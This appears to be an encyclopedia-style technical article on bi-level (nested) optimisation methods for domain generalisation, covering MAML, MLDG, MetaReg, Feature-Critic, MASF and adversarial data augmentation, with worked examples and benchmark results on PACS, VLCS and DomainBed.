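# Bi-level optimisation in domain generalisation

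## Domain shift and nested optimisation

Domain generalisation is the area of machine learning concerned with training models to work on kinds of data absent from their training. For example, a classifier trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons of animals may have to identify animals in pencil sketches, or a diagnostic model trained on scans from four hospitals may be used at a fifth. Ordinary training assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and accuracy often falls sharply when they do not. The simplest approach is to pool all the available data and train one model to minimise the average error. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and it is the standard baseline in the field.

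Bi-level methods replace the single objective with two, one nested inside the other. The inner problem fits the model, and the outer problem then adjusts something the fit depends on, such as a starting point, a representation or a regulariser, so that the fitted model also works after a simulated change of domain. Researchers brought the idea to domain generalisation in 2017 from meta-learning, the study of training procedures that improve with experience of many tasks. It is harder to establish that the nesting itself helps than that a given method scores well, because bi-level methods usually include other changes, such as extra data augmentation, new loss terms or more tuning.

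### Domains and how they differ

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, define a domain as data sampled from a joint distribution $P(x,y)$ of inputs $x$ and labels $y$. Photographs and sketches of the same seven kinds of object are therefore two domains, since the images differ in distribution even though the classes agree. The learner receives labelled examples from $M$ source domains, no two with the same distribution, and looks for a predictor $h$ with the smallest expected loss on a target domain:

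$$\min_h \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_{\text{target}}}\,[\ell(h(x),y)].$$

The target distribution differs from every source distribution, and the learner has no target examples, labelled or unlabelled, during training. The lack of target data separates domain generalisation from domain adaptation, where the learner has some, usually unlabelled. $M$ may be as small as one.

The source data do not guarantee that such a predictor exists. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) stresses that every domain generalisation algorithm has to assume some regularity shared by the source and target domains, that different algorithms assume different regularities, and that nobody can test these assumptions in advance.

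A joint distribution factors into $P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, and either factor can change between domains. A change in $P(x)$ is a covariate shift. Suppose a village practice and an emergency ward both record a fever whenever the thermometer reads above 38 °C. Most readings in the practice are near 37 and many on the ward are near 39, so the input distributions differ while the rule stays the same. A change in $P(y\mid x)$ is a conditional shift. If the ward uses a threshold of 37.5 °C instead, a reading of 37.8 counts as a fever on the ward but not in the practice, and no rule based on the reading alone can be right in both.

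Both terms also apply to features, the quantities that a network computes from its input. A covariate shift in the inputs can become a conditional shift in the features if the network discards the wrong information. In the earlier example, where the 38 °C rule holds in both places, the model might keep only whether a reading exceeds 37 °C. Most patients above 37 °C on the ward have a fever, but few of those in the village do. The relation between label and feature therefore differs between the two places, although the relation between label and raw reading is the same.

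Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz think that in most of the usual image benchmarks, the domain changes how the images look but probably not the true mapping from image to label. Their exception is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours. The correlation between colour and label ranges from 0.1 in one domain to 0.9 in another, while the correlation between digit shape and label stays at 0.75 throughout. Colour is therefore a better cue than shape in the second domain but a very poor one in the first.

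### The two-level problem

The general bi-level problem is

$$\min_w F(w, v^*(w)) \quad \text{where} \quad v^*(w) = \arg\min_v G(w,v).$$

Here $v$ stands for the inner variables, usually the model's weights, and $w$ for the outer ones. The inner loss is $G$ and the outer loss is $F$. In *An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization*, Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues (2023) trace the form back to Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first, knowing how a follower will respond. Their machine-learning example is choosing a small training set from a large one. In this example, $w$ marks the chosen examples, $v$ is the model after training on them, and $F$ is its error on validation data, so one has to train on a choice of examples before judging it.

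This is not the same as minimising $F+G$ over both sets of variables together. In a joint problem the weights $v$ can move to reduce $F$ directly. In the nested problem $v$ depends on $G$ alone, and $w$ can lower the outer loss only directly or by changing what the inner fit produces. The chain rule separates the two routes:

$$\frac{dF}{dw} = \nabla_w F + \left(\frac{dv^*}{dw}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_v F .$$

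The whole expression is the nested gradient. Its second term measures how changing $w$ affects the outer loss by changing the inner solution.

To find $dv^*/dw$ exactly, one can use the fact that $\nabla_v G(w,v^*(w))=0$ at the inner minimum, whatever the value of $w$. Differentiating that equation gives

$$\frac{dv^*}{dw} = -\left(\nabla^2_{vv}G\right)^{-1}\nabla^2_{vw}G .$$

The formula requires a unique, well-behaved inner minimum, which deep networks do not have. It also requires inverting a matrix with one row for every weight of the model. Most domain generalisation methods therefore replace the exact inner solution with one or a few gradient steps.

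### The gradient through one inner step

Let the inner step run from $v_0$ to $v_1 = v_0 - \alpha\nabla_v G(w,v_0)$, with step size $\alpha$. If $v_0$ does not depend on $w$, then $dv_1/dw = -\alpha\nabla^2_{vw}G(w,v_0)$, and the nested gradient becomes

$$\frac{dF}{dw} = \nabla_w F(w,v_1) - \alpha\left[\nabla^2_{vw}G(w,v_0)\right]^{\top}\nabla_v F(w,v_1).$$

The expression no longer contains an inverse, but it still contains a second derivative of $G$, because the step includes a gradient of $G$, which we differentiate again.

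In the best-known case the outer variable is the starting point itself. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced this algorithm, known as MAML, to find initial weights from which a model can learn a new task in a few steps. Now $v_0=w$, both losses depend only on the model's weights, and

$$\frac{d}{dw}F\big(w-\alpha\nabla G(w)\big) = \big(I-\alpha\nabla^2G(w)\big)\,\nabla F\big(w-\alpha\nabla G(w)\big).$$

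The last factor is the ordinary gradient of the outer loss at the point where the step ends. The matrix in front of it accounts for how changing the starting point also changes the step. In *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) write out the case of several steps, where the single matrix becomes a product of such matrices, one per step. Plain backpropagation through that product requires keeping the whole inner trajectory in memory.

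In an example with one parameter $t$, the inner loss is $(t-2)^2/2$, with its minimum at 2, and the loss on a held-out domain is $3t^2/2$, with its minimum at 0. At the starting value $t=1$, increasing $t$ lowers the inner loss but raises the held-out loss.

- The inner gradient at 1 is $1-2=-1$, so a step of size 0.1 leads to $1+0.1=1.1$.
- The held-out loss has the gradient $3t$, which is 3.3 at the new point.
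- The inner loss has the second derivative 1, so the correcting factor is $1-0.1\times1=0.9$.
- The nested gradient is $0.9\times3.3=2.97$.

The held-out gradient would be 3 without an inner step. The inner step moves the parameter further from the held-out minimum, which raises the gradient to 3.3. The correcting factor then reduces it to 2.97.

The first-order approximation leaves the factor out. It treats the inner gradient as a constant, which replaces the matrix with the identity, and gives 3.3. The inner step still determines where the outer loss is measured, but the calculation needs no second derivative. Finn and colleagues compared both versions on MiniImagenet, a collection of small photographs, where a model had to tell apart five classes absent from its earlier training. With one labelled example per class, accuracy was 48.70% with the full gradient and 48.07% with the approximation.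 With five examples per class, it was 63.11% and 63.15%. The differences are well within the error margins, and the approximation sped up network computation by about a third. Finn and colleagues suggest that the results are similar partly because networks with rectified linear units, which set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, are almost linear locally, so their second derivatives may be close to zero.

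That result is empirical, comes from one benchmark, and carries no guarantee. Chayti and Jaggi (2024), in *A New First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithm with Convergence Guarantees*, note that the approximation has a bias which further training cannot remove. The one-parameter example shows how such a bias arises when the outer objective has more than one term. Minimising the sum of the inner loss at $t$ and the held-out loss after the step gives about $t=0.43$ with exact gradients and about 0.38 with first-order gradients. Pooled training, which adds the two losses without a step, gives 0.50. Dropping the factor gives the held-out domain too much weight, and taking smaller or more outer steps leads to the same wrong value. Some later methods estimate the missing term from differences between ordinary gradients, which takes moderately more computation.

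Calling MAML a bi-level problem is odd, because its single inner step works by stopping short of the inner minimum. If the inner problem in the example were solved exactly, the solution would be 2 from any start, and the nested gradient with respect to the start would be zero. One repair, which Chayti and Jaggi adopt from earlier work, is to add a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|v-w\|^2$ to the inner loss, so that even its exact minimum stays near the starting point. The constant $\lambda$ acts as an inverse step size. With $\lambda=10$, the inner minimum in the example is at about 1.09 and the nested gradient is about 2.98, close to the one-step value.

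### What goes at each level

MAML adapts to a new task using a few labelled examples, so the inner step also runs at test time. In domain generalisation, no target data is available and the model is deployed unchanged. The inner step is therefore used only during training, where it produces the model on which the outer loss is evaluated.

Methods differ widely in how they use the inner and outer problems. In *Learning to Generalize*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2018) take a gradient step on some source domains and measure the updated model's loss on another. In *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit the classifier to a single source domain in the inner problem and train a separate encoder in the outer problem on surrogate domains, which are artificial variants of the source images. Both methods use the held-out or surrogate domains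 that simulate a change of domain only in the outer problem. This is common, but some methods also put a measure of the difference between domains into the inner problem.

A held-out or surrogate domain supplies labelled data as well as a test, and a pooled model could train on the same data directly. A fair comparison therefore needs a pooled baseline trained on that data, because a gain over a baseline without it could come from the extra data rather than the nesting.

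The simulated shift must also resemble the real one. *Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* (Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2024) lists among the main difficulties of the approach too little variety in the training episodes and a target too far from all the sources. One line of theory reviewed by Wang and colleagues makes the first difficulty more precise. It assumes that source and target domains are all drawn from one distribution over domains, and bounds the gap between the average risk on the sources and the average risk over all possible targets. Part of that bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of source domains, however many examples each domain contains. Standard benchmarks offer three to five sources at a time, a very small sample.

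### Leave-one-domain-out testing

Researchers usually test domain generalisation by training a model on all but one of a dataset's domains and measuring its accuracy on the remaining one, the target. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of training on photographs, art paintings and cartoons and testing on sketches. Researchers repeat the test with each domain as the target and report the average accuracy. A bi-level method also sets aside a source domain during an inner step, but that domain's labels, unlike the target's, influence the final weights. Papers often call this source domain the "meta-test" domain, which makes it easy to confuse with the target. Researchers may separately hold out a source domain to choose settings such as the learning rate.

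Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built this procedure into DomainBed, a public software suite that also limits tuning to 20 random settings for each algorithm on each target. They ran their whole study three times, with new random splits of the data each time. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) still follows DomainBed's protocol on the first five of the datasets below.

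- **PACS** has 9,991 images of seven classes in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.
- **VLCS** combines 10,729 photographs of five classes from four older collections (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and VOC2007), so its domains differ mainly in how people gathered and framed the pictures.
- **OfficeHome** has about 15,600 images of 65 kinds of everyday object, as art, clip art, product pictures without a background and ordinary photographs.
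- **TerraIncognita** has 24,788 pictures of wild animals in ten classes, from automatic cameras at four locations.
- **DomainNet**, by far the largest, has 586,575 images of 345 classes in six domains: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches.
- **Digits** has a single source, the handwritten numerals of MNIST, and four targets: house numbers from street photographs (SVHN), MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds (MNIST-M), synthetic digits (SYN) and handwritten postcodes (USPS).

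Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced PACS in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because VLCS had become too easy. They compared the average features of a deep network across domains and found a clearly larger divergence in PACS than in VLCS. They also argued that sketches and particular styles of art are scarce, so a model for them has to learn from more plentiful data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz object that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would do best to collect and label a few. They would rather see tests across different hospitals, or on self-driving cars in different cities. Of the six datasets, TerraIncognita comes closest to this, since ecologists do install cameras at new sites.

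Average accuracy across target domains can hide large differences between them. In the 2020 DomainBed experiments, pooled training reached 97.8% on PACS when photographs were the target and 77.9% when cartoons were. On VLCS, accuracy ranged from 97.6% for Caltech101 to 63.3% for LabelMe, and on DomainNet from 60.6% for photographs to 12.8% for quick drawings. The accuracy on PACS photographs was high partly because the network had already been trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, before it was fine-tuned on the other domains.

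Heidari and colleagues train on a single source domain, the photographs of PACS, and test on the dataset's other three domains, with a smaller network than the one in DomainBed. Their accuracies are not comparable with leave-one-domain-out accuracies on PACS, where the model trains on three domains.

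## Training on some source domains and testing on another, 2017 to 2019

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers published four methods that repeatedly divide the source domains in two, fit a model to one part and evaluate it on the other. All four borrow from MAML, a few-shot learning algorithm published in 2017. They differ mainly in which loss they compute on the held-out part and what they adjust with it.

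### From new tasks to new domains

MAML trains on a collection of tasks. In each round it draws several tasks $T$, takes a gradient step on a few examples of each, always starting from the shared weights $w$, and measures each adapted model on fresh examples of the same task. It then changes the shared weights to reduce the total:

$$\min_w \sum_T L_T^{\text{fresh}}\big(w-\alpha\nabla L_T(w)\big).$$

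Finn and colleagues illustrated MAML with sine waves. Each task was to learn one wave, with its own height and phase, from a few points. A small network trained with MAML could fit a new wave from five points. When all the points lay in one half of the range, it still filled in the other half. A network trained on all the waves together, without the inner step, adapted badly. Finn and colleagues attributed this to contradictory training data, since different waves give different outputs for the same input.

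Most image benchmarks for domain generalisation probably contain no such contradictions, so pooled training is a strong alternative. Methods for unseen domains also use the MAML step only during training, because they have no target examples to adapt to.

### The MLDG algorithm

Da Li and colleagues proposed the first such method, meta-learning domain generalisation (MLDG), in *Learning to Generalize*.

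1. Split the source domains at random into a training part $A$ and a held-out part $B$. With three sources, $A$ might contain photographs and cartoons, and $B$ sketches.
2. Compute the average loss $L_A(w)$ on a batch from $A$, and its gradient.
3. Take a virtual step to $w' = w-\alpha\nabla L_A(w)$.
4. Measure the loss on a batch from $B$ at the new point, $L_B(w')$.
5. Return to $w$ and update it with step size $\gamma$ along the gradient of the two losses together. Discard $w'$.

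The objective is

$$\min_w \; L_A(w)+\beta\,L_B\big(w-\alpha\nabla L_A(w)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the virtual step and $\beta$ the weight of the held-out loss. In the image experiments, Li and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 and both step sizes to 0.0005.

MAML's objective contains only losses after adaptation. MLDG adds the loss before the step, because the model has to work without one.

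In the earlier one-parameter example, the loss on $A$ is lowest at $t=2$, and the loss on $B$, which curves more sharply, is lowest at $t=0$. Pooled training stops at $t=0.5$, where the gradients from $A$ and $B$, $-1.5$ and $1.5$, cancel. In MLDG, a virtual step of size 0.1 on $A$ raises the gradient from $B$ to 1.755, so $t$ continues to fall until it reaches about 0.43, the value given earlier. If the two domains swap roles half of the time, as under random splits, $t$ settles at about 0.41.

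MLDG's compromise between the two domains is therefore closer to the minimum of the more sharply curved loss. This helps on a third domain whose minimum is at 0.2 and hurts on one whose minimum is at 0.8. The objective does not guarantee that the new compromise suits the target domain.

### First results for MLDG

Li and colleagues began with an artificial two-dimensional problem. They made nine domains by bending a straight diagonal boundary between two classes in different ways, and trained on eight. A small network trained on the pooled data learned a boundary that curved in one corner, while the MLDG networks learned nearly straight ones.

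The PACS experiments used AlexNet, an already old image network from 2012, with weights pretrained on ImageNet. Average accuracy over the four target domains was 67.24% with pooled training and 70.01% with MLDG. The gain was largest on sketches, where accuracy rose from 53.08% to 58.96%, and was 1.3 points each on photographs and art paintings.

Li and colleagues' most important control for judging the nesting set $\alpha=0$, which removes the virtual step and makes the objective the plain sum of the two losses. Everything else stayed the same, including the random splits. This version reached 67.93%, so about 2.1 of the 2.8 points came from the virtual step. Using MLDG only in the fully connected layers at the end of the network gave 68.89%, and a variant that rewarded similar gradients directly, without a virtual step, gave 68.43%. They reported these accuracies without error margins, which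 makes one-point differences hard to interpret.

The method did better in two simulated control problems, where the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. In the first, a policy has to balance a pole on a moving cart and earns one point per time step, up to 200. The researchers trained it on six pole lengths and tested it on three new ones. Pooling all six lengths averaged 97 points (standard deviation 73), training on a single randomly chosen length averaged 134, and MLDG averaged 165. When the mass of the cart also varied, pooled training reached 144 and MLDG 171. In the second problem, a car with a weak engine has to build up momentum to climb a hill. On hills of new heights, MLDG and pooled training both failed in 5% of trials, but in successful trials MLDG needed about 126 steps, against 141 for pooled training.

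Li and colleagues suggest that averaging the rewards of distinct problems can be harmful. Poles of different lengths may require different movements, which makes them more like Finn's sine waves than like photographs and cartoons of the same animal. This may be why pooling was so much weaker here than on PACS.

### Learning a penalty for the classifier

*MetaReg* (Balaji, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa, 2018) raised two objections to MLDG. An objective designed for fast adaptation might not suit a setting with no examples to adapt to, and differentiating through an update of a whole deep network would take a lot of computation. The first objection has some force, since MLDG computes its held-out loss with adapted weights, $w'$, that are not used at test time. But it is not decisive, because MLDG also trains the unadapted weights directly.

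Their own method keeps the model's weights out of the outer problem. The outer variables are instead the coefficients of a regulariser, a term added to the training loss to favour some weights over others. If $v$ stands for the weights of the classifier, the regulariser is

$$R_w(v)=\sum_i w_i\,|v_i|,$$

with one coefficient $w_i$ for each weight. A positive coefficient pulls its weight towards zero. A negative one, which the method allows, pushes it away from zero.

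Balaji and colleagues first train a feature network on all the source data and freeze it. They then train a separate classifier on each source domain. To update the regulariser, they copy the classifier of one domain, $a$, and train the copy for several more steps on data from $a$ with the regulariser. They measure the copy's loss on a different domain, $b$, without the regulariser, and change the regulariser's coefficients to reduce that loss. Once the coefficients have settled, they fix these values and train a new classifier from scratch on all the sources. During the updates, they periodically return to early stages of the classifiers' training so that the coefficients are useful from the start of the final run.

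If the copy takes only one step, of size $\alpha$, the nested gradient is simple:

$$\frac{\partial L_b(v')}{\partial w_i} = -\alpha\,\text{sign}(v_i)\,\frac{\partial L_b}{\partial v_i}(v').$$

If the classifier for photographs relies on a positive weight, and lowering that weight would reduce the loss on sketches, then the last derivative is positive and the whole expression is negative. Gradient descent therefore raises $w_i$, and the penalty shrinks that weight more strongly from then on. Second derivatives of the network's loss are needed only when there are several steps, because each later gradient then depends on the weights the earlier steps produced.

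The first reviewer of *MetaReg* for NIPS (2018) saw its main contribution as learning a regulariser instead of a set of starting parameters. MetaReg also fits the general two-level form more closely than MLDG, which uses the same weights at both levels.

On PACS, MetaReg raised average accuracy from 69.28% to 72.62% with AlexNet. Balaji and colleagues also tested two deeper networks, regularising only the last layer. Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 81.7% with ResNet-18 and from 82.6% to 83.6% with ResNet-50. On Amazon reviews of four kinds of product, where the model had to tell good ratings from bad ones, accuracy rose from 80.7% to 81.2%.

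An ablation with art paintings as the target and ResNet-18 suggests that learning the coefficients improved accuracy. Pooled training reached 79.9%, the same kind of penalty with every coefficient set to 1 reached 79.7%, and learned coefficients reached 83.7%. A learned penalty on squared weights reached 83.2%, and a small neural network used as the regulariser reached 83.3%. Coefficients learned from a tenth of the data still reached 82.9%. However, Balaji and colleagues did not try learning the coefficients with both parts of each episode drawn from the same domain, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the simulated shift and how much from a well-tuned regulariser.

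### Learning a loss on the features

MetaReg does not regularise the feature network. In *Feature-Critic Networks for Heterogeneous Domain Generalisation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) aimed to improve the features. Learning a coefficient for each weight of a large feature network would double the number of parameters, so they instead trained a small second network, the critic. It takes the features of a batch of images as input, without the labels, and outputs a single non-negative number, which they used as an additional loss for the feature network.

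The outer variables $w$ are now the critic's parameters, and $v$ are the weights of the feature network. Each iteration compares two virtual updates on the training part $A$, one with the ordinary classification loss and one that also includes the critic's output $h_w$:

$$v_{\text{old}}=v-\alpha\nabla L_A(v),\qquad v_{\text{new}}=v_{\text{old}}-\alpha\nabla_v h_w .$$

The critic then learns to make the second update better than the first on the held-out part:

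$$\min_w\;\tanh\big(L_B(v_{\text{new}})-L_B(v_{\text{old}})\big).$$

The hyperbolic tangent is close to the identity for small differences and flattens for large ones, so a single unusual batch cannot change the critic much. Only $v_{\text{new}}$ depends on $w$, through the step on $h_w$, so the nested gradient is the one-step formula of the previous section with $h_w$ as the inner loss, multiplied by the slope of the hyperbolic tangent.

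The feature network trains on $L_A$ and the critic's output. In each iteration, the held-out labels affect the network only through the critic, whereas in MLDG the held-out loss changes the model directly. The model still trains directly on each source domain in the iterations where that domain belongs to $A$.

Yiying Li and colleagues tested the method on PACS with AlexNet, using both training setups from earlier papers, which had trained either on each source domain's training images alone or on its training and validation images together. With the training images alone, average accuracy was 68.7% for pooled training and 70.4% for the critic. With both, it was 69.1% for pooled training and 72.1% for the critic, slightly below the 72.6% that Balaji and colleagues had published.

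The experiment they emphasised most used domains that do not share the same classes. They trained ResNet-18 features on six image collections, including traffic signs, handwritten characters and ImageNet, then applied the fixed features to four others: aircraft, textures, flowers and human actions. They trained a simple classifier on labelled data from each target, so the targets were not entirely unseen. Average accuracy was 38.7% with the original ImageNet features, 40.3% after pooled training and 42.3% with the critic. MetaReg, adapted to act on the whole feature network, reached only 34.0%. On textures the original ImageNet features did best, at 41.7% against 38.9% for the critic, so training on more collections lowered accuracy there even with the critic.

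The loss curves on rotated handwritten digits show how the critic affected the outer problem during training. At first the critic, which starts with random parameters, made the held-out loss worse. It then began to reduce the loss, and finally had almost no effect. Yiying Li and colleagues conclude that the feature network had absorbed all the information in the critic. A simpler explanation is that there was probably little left to improve on the held-out domain, because every source domain takes its turn in the training part, where the classification loss had fallen almost to zero.

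### Class relations and clusters at the held-out step

MLDG, MetaReg and the critic all evaluate the fitted model by its classification loss on the held-out domain. *Domain Generalization via Model-Agnostic Learning of Semantic Features* (Dou, Castro and colleagues, 2019) introduced MASF, which replaces this loss with two losses on the structure of the features.

Like MLDG, MASF first splits the source domains at random and takes a virtual step on the classification loss of the training part. It then uses the updated network to compute an alignment loss and a clustering loss.

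The alignment loss measures how differently the network confuses classes across domains. For each class in each domain, MASF averages the features of the matching images in the batch and passes the average through the classifier. It slightly flattens the resulting probabilities so that less likely classes count for more. It then compares the probabilities from a training domain with those from a held-out domain using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, averaged over both directions.

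Suppose the average photographed dog gets the probabilities 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for horse and 0.1 for house. If the average cartoon dog gets 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the alignment loss is about 0.15. If the cartoon dog instead gets 0.6, 0.27 and 0.13, the alignment loss is only about 0.02. The classification loss is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the 0.6 for the right class. The alignment loss also depends on the wrong classes, and it is lower when the model rates a cartoon dog as more like a horse than a house, as it does a photographed dog.

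The clustering loss acts on single images from all the source domains. A small additional network maps their features into a space where MASF measures distances. For an image $a$, another image $p$ of the same class and an image $n$ of a different class, the loss is

$$\max\{0,\; d(a,p)^2-d(a,n)^2+\xi\}.$$

The loss is zero once the squared distance to the image of the other class exceeds the squared distance to the image of the same class by at least the margin $\xi$. Dou and colleagues first applied such a loss directly to the features, but this constrained the features too much and hurt accuracy on unseen domains.

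The final update follows the gradient of the classification loss on the training part, computed at the original weights, plus the two new losses at the weights reached by the virtual step. On PACS with AlexNet, average accuracy rose from 71.70% for pooled training to 75.21%, and accuracy on sketches rose from 61.13% to 67.33%. On VLCS, with fixed features from an older network and two trainable layers, average accuracy rose from 72.19% to 74.11%. Dou and colleagues also used the method to segment brain scans from four clinical centres.

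Their ablation on PACS separates the new losses from the nesting:

| Training | Without the virtual step | With the virtual step |
|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 71.70% | 72.52% |
| With alignment | 72.60% | 73.93% |
| With clustering | 73.22% | 74.02% |
| With both | 73.88% | 75.21% |

Adding both losses to ordinary pooled training gained 2.2 points, and computing them after a virtual step gained another 1.3, so more than half of the improvement did not need nesting. The 72.52% entry is Dou and colleagues' own version of MLDG. It gained 0.8 points over pooled training, compared with the 2.8 that Da Li and colleagues had found, and on sketches it was 1.2 points worse than pooled training.

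### The size of the gains

These results looked like steady progress at the time. In July 2019, *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations* described MLDG and MetaReg as state of the art on PACS. Dou and colleagues took the success of such methods as evidence that exposing a model to simulated shifts helps it on unseen domains. The original PACS results are below.

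| Method | Network | Pooled training | Method | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLDG | AlexNet | 67.2% | 70.0% | 2.8 |
| MetaReg | AlexNet | 69.3% | 72.6% | 3.3 |
| MetaReg | ResNet-18 | 79.9% | 81.7% | 1.8 |
| MetaReg | ResNet-50 | 82.6% | 83.6% | 1.0 |
| Feature-Critic, training images | AlexNet | 68.7% | 70.4% | 1.7 |
| Feature-Critic, with validation images | AlexNet | 69.1% | 72.1% | 3.0 |
| MASF | AlexNet | 71.7% | 75.2% | 3.5 |
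| MASF | ResNet-18 | 79.2% | 81.0% | 1.8 |
| MASF | ResNet-50 | 81.1% | 82.7% | 1.5 |

Every method beat its own paper's baseline, which was trained on the pooled source domains. But the AlexNet baselines ranged from 67.2% to 71.7%, and this 4.5-point difference is larger than any method's gain. The baseline reported by Dou and colleagues was more accurate than MLDG was in its original paper. MetaReg and MASF also gained less over their baselines on the ResNets than on AlexNet. Replacing AlexNet with ResNet-18 raised baseline accuracy by far more than any of the methods did.

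Part of the confusion arose because the official division of PACS into training and validation images changed after MetaReg appeared. *Learning to Balance Specificity and Invariance for In and Out of Domain* (2020) notes this change and therefore uses MetaReg results from a later re-run. When Yiying Li and colleagues re-ran MetaReg with AlexNet on the training images alone, it scored 69.9%, only 1.2 points above their pooled baseline.

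Li, Yang and colleagues (2020), some of whom had worked on MLDG, published a less favourable comparison in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization*. They re-implemented pooled training, MLDG and MetaReg and averaged 20 runs of each. On VLCS, MLDG scored slightly higher than pooled training (72.3% against 71.2%), and MetaReg scored lower (70.4%). On IXMAS, a set of human actions filmed by five cameras, where the target is a camera absent from training, MLDG (91.9%) and MetaReg (91.8%) both scored slightly lower than pooled training (92.2%). They also reported that the pooled baseline in the MetaReg paper was hard to reproduce. Because these results all came from one group's code and settings, they are better evidence about the methods than numbers copied from separate papers. DomainBed attempted a broader comparison of the same kind.

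### Classification losses and the features

Jia and Zhang (2024) argue in *Meta-Learning the Invariant Representation for Domain Generalization* that MLDG and MetaReg share a weakness, because both use the classification loss in the inner and outer problems, and that loss is far removed from the features. Dou and colleagues made much the same point about MLDG in 2019, noting that its held-out loss uses only the class probabilities.

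A short calculation makes the objection more exact. Let $z$ be the features of an image, $W$ the matrix of the last layer, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ the vector with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the features is

$$\nabla_z L = W^{\top}(p-y).$$

The entries of $p-y$ sum to zero, so with the seven classes of PACS, the gradient always lies in a space of at most six dimensions, while the last hidden layer of AlexNet has 4,096. Photographs and sketches can differ in all the remaining directions without affecting the loss. The gradient also vanishes once the network classifies an image correctly and confidently, however far that image lies from others of its class.

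The calculation does not prove that the differences do harm, because differences in a direction that the last layer ignores cannot affect predictions, even on the target domain. Harm is more likely in the few directions that the classifier uses. There the classification loss allows dogs from two domains to form separate clusters, as long as both are on the correct side of the boundary, and dogs from a third domain may then fall on the wrong side. Dou and colleagues give a similar reason for their clustering loss. Their ablation supports the objection, since the two losses on feature structure improved results more without a virtual step than the virtual step did with the classification loss.

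There is also some evidence that classification losses affect the features in the intended way. In their 2020 paper, Da Li and colleagues trained a network on VLCS to recognise which domain an image came from, then switched to training it on the object classes. After the switch, the domain classifier's loss was higher with MLDG than with pooled training. They conclude that MLDG had made the domains harder to tell apart. But they had stopped training the network on domains by then, so the higher loss could also mean that MLDG had moved the features further from those the domain classifier had been trained on.

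Jia and Zhang propose using a measure of discrepancy between domains at both levels. MASF does this only in part, because its inner step still uses the classification loss.

### Memory and time

None of these methods makes the final model larger or slower. MLDG adds no parameters, and the regulariser, the critic and MASF's distance network are not needed after training. The methods require extra resources only during training. Like MAML, MLDG must keep the intermediate results of its virtual step in memory. MetaReg must keep those of several steps, but only for the classifier, which is a single layer in a ResNet.

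Unlike some earlier methods, MLDG uses a model that does not grow with the number of domains. The previous best method on PACS gave each domain some parameters of its own. Da Li and colleagues estimated that this method needed about 2 GB of memory per domain, so a graphics card of the time could hold at most five source domains.

The 2020 paper by Da Li and colleagues also gives training times for 3,000 iterations on PACS with ResNet-18 on the same machine. Pooled training took 11 minutes, MetaReg 20 and MLDG 50. MLDG was therefore feasible on a ResNet, which Balaji and colleagues had doubted, but it took four and a half times as long as pooled training. Dou and colleagues had written that second derivatives add little to the training time, but they were describing their VLCS experiment, in which only a few small layers needed training.

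The same paper proposes a sequential version of MLDG. It puts the source domains in random order and measures the loss on each one after a virtual step on those before it. Three domains have six possible orders but only three choices of a single held-out domain, so the training episodes are more varied. This version took 73 minutes, although it leaves out the second derivatives. It reached 73.5% on VLCS and 92.8% on IXMAS, better than both MLDG and pooled training.

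A faster approximation took 11 minutes, practically the same as pooled training. It takes ordinary gradient steps on one domain after another, starting from $w$ and ending at some point $\tilde w$, and then moves the original weights part of the way there:

$$w \leftarrow w+\gamma(\tilde w-w).$$

It scored 72.8% on VLCS and 92.7% on IXMAS, again above MLDG and pooled training on both datasets. The procedure does not compute a gradient through a virtual step. With $\gamma=1$ it would be ordinary training on batches that each come from a single domain.

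## Generating new domains from a single source, 2018 to 2026

MLDG and its successors hold out one source domain while fitting a model to the others. With a single source there is nothing to hold out, so researchers have to generate new domains from its data. They call this setting single domain generalisation.

Researchers first created artificial domains by making adversarial changes to pixels, later by applying ordinary image transformations such as rotation and colour inversion, and most recently by using pretrained image generators. Two of these methods, M-ADA and BiSDG, also use nested optimisation. As far as the published ablations allow a comparison, better artificial domains raised accuracy far more than nesting did.

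### The worst case near the source

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, proposed to minimise the worst risk over all distributions near the source. If $P_0$ is the source distribution and $w$ the model's weights, their method, ADA, starts from the problem

$$\min_w\;\sup_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(w;x,y)].$$

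The value of this problem is an upper bound on the model's average loss in every domain within distance $\rho$ of the source. The bound does not apply to a target farther away, and nobody knows the target's distance in advance.

The distance $D$ is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving examples. In ADA, moving an example from $x_0$ to $x$ costs

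$$c_w(x,x_0)=\tfrac12\,\|z(x)-z(x_0)\|^2,$$

where $z$ stands for the features in the network's last hidden layer. Changing the label has an infinite cost, so ADA considers only covariate shifts. Measuring distance in features has a clear purpose. A coloured background changes most of the pixels around a digit, but a good network computes nearly the same features for it, so coloured digits can count as close to grey ones. In the digit experiments, this distance led to better accuracy on unseen domains than a distance in pixels.

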